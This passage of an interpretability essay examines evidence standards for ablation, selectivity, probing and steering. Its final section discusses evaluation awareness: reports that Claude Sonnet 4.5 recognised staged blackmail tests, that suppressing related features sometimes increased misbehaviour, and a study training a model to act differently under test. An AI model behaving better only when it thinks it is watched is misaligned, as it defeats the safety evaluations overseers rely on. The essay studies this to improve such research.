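Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective units at all. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that when Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training, networks could do without it and sometimes performed better. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity seems to matter for learning early on. Selectivity for a class is a poor guide to a unit's general importance, but some selective units clearly help the network recognise what they respond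 to. Morcos and colleagues did not test units selective for narrower features, such as textures.

Reverse inference depends on how selectively a unit responds, which is separate from whether the network needs that unit. If a unit fires only for dogs, its firing is excellent evidence of a dog, even if disabling the unit changes nothing. A unit that the network cannot do without may respond to so many things that its activity does not indicate which of them is present.

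Selectivity is also a risky basis for comparing networks with brains. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Murty (2026) searched 35 trained networks for units that responded most to faces, bodies or scenes. They found such units reliably, but the units responded to 515 photographs differently from the corresponding brain regions. After correction for noise, responses in the fusiform face area correlated at 0.98 between people. The correlation between people and the best network's face units was 0.32 lower. "Face-selective" can describe a unit that responds only to faces or one that responds to everything but slightly more to faces, so a unit and a brain region that share the label may not share a function, and the label is weak evidence that they do.

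Dipani and Murty also removed the selective units and found that the remaining units predicted brain responses about as well as before. Hu and colleagues cite this study, alongside Morcos and colleagues, as evidence that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its importance for a task. But Dipani and Murty tested how well the networks predict brain responses, not how well they recognise pictures.

### What an intervention leaves open

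Even an intervention on a single component measures the response of the whole network. Hu and colleagues describe work by Rushing and Nanda on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens in a language model. When the researchers ablated some heads, later parts of the model partly compensated, by an amount that varied with the input. Suppose a head normally adds 4 points to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds 3 extra points when the first is missing. Ablating the first head then lowers the score by only 1 point, which understates that head's contribution.

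Interventions can also overstate a component's role. In an example from Hu and colleagues, suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden loss apparently disturbs other circuits that do not depend on the region in the long run. In neural networks, the size of an effect can also depend on how the intervention is done. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activity did more damage than setting it to zero.

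Even when a component has a real effect on a model's behaviour, what it does may still be unclear. Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies stop once they have found such a component. They cite research on how language models recall facts, which found that knowing which layers carry a fact is a poor guide to which layers to change to edit it. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers may have misunderstood what the layers do because they never worked out how the model produces its answer step by step.

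Hu and colleagues turn these problems into a set of principles for drawing conclusions about networks. The most relevant ones separate three claims that researchers often run together:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The network represents some information | Researchers can read the information from its activations |
| The network uses the information | Removing or changing the information alters later activity or behaviour as expected |
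| A component has a particular causal role | Interventions give results that one account of the component predicts and its rivals do not |

Their other principles are that every result depends on how researchers measured it, and that the choice to study neurons, features or larger patterns is a hypothesis. Researchers should also work out how the roles of different components depend on one another, and what stays the same when conditions change, such as the stable subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

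Inferring a component's causal role from its use resembles the reverse inference that Poldrack criticised. A change in behaviour, like an activation, may have several explanations, and it supports one of them only if it would be less likely under the others. Intervening on a component removes the worry that it is a by-product, but researchers still need to compare rival explanations.

### A model that recognises a test

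A safety test is less informative if the model detects that it is being tested, because it may behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic looked for signs of such detection inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model released in 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. These features were active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed the features by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

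Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the researchers steered with sparse autoencoder features and with directions from contrasting texts, such as statements that a scenario was fictional or real.

The activations alone are weak evidence that the model recognised a test. The emails were both fake and suspicious, so a feature for suspicious content could have been active even if the model took them to be real. If such a feature were active on 90% of staged emails and 80% of genuine attempts at fraud, observing it would multiply the odds of a test by only about 1.1.

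Probes face a similar difficulty. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. This is good evidence that the model represents some difference between the two, but the difference might be in style or format.

Steering provides evidence that the model uses a feature, which a probe does not. Suppressing these features would not have changed the model's behaviour if the rest of the model had not used them. However, steering also disturbs anything else represented along the same directions. Useful controls include random directions of the same size, which Elazar and colleagues used, and features with unrelated labels.

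The causal role is the hardest part to establish. On one account, the features mark the model's recognition of a test, and the model behaves well because it expects someone to be checking. On another, they mark a general suspicion of wrongdoing, which makes the model more careful with anybody. Suppressing them in the blackmail test should increase misbehaviour on either account, so that result does little to separate the two. Other experiments could:

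| Experiment | If the features mark recognition of a test | If they mark suspicion of wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress them in the staged blackmail emails | More misbehaviour | More misbehaviour |
| Suppress them during a real harmful request, with no sign of a test | Little change | More misbehaviour |
| Suppress them during an obvious but harmless test, such as a quiz | Fewer remarks about being tested | Little change |

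The fall in remarks about being tested is some evidence of recognition, but it is also ambiguous, because a model that found nothing suspicious in the emails would have less reason to call them a test. What a model mentions can also differ from what it represents. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures the two separately in six open models, using a probe to detect the internal representation and another language model to judge the text. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic has since looked for unspoken recognition in a later model, Claude Mythos, and studied the effect of suppressing it.

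Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, avoid much of the ambiguity by building the link between recognition and behaviour into a model. They trained it to write type hints, notes about the kinds of data in a Python program, more often in tests than in ordinary use. When they then steered the model against recognising a test, it wrote code in tests as it would in ordinary use. They had taken the steering direction from the model before this training, so they could not have fitted it to the habit they wanted to suppress. Type hints also have nothing to do with wrongdoing, so general suspicion cannot explain the result.

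This is strong evidence that steering can affect a model's recognition of a test, at least when researchers have created the behaviour that depends on that recognition. The researchers here also knew how the model behaved in ordinary use, so they could check that steering reproduced that behaviour. To make the same check for a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers would have to compare its steered behaviour in tests with its behaviour when real users put it in similar situations.
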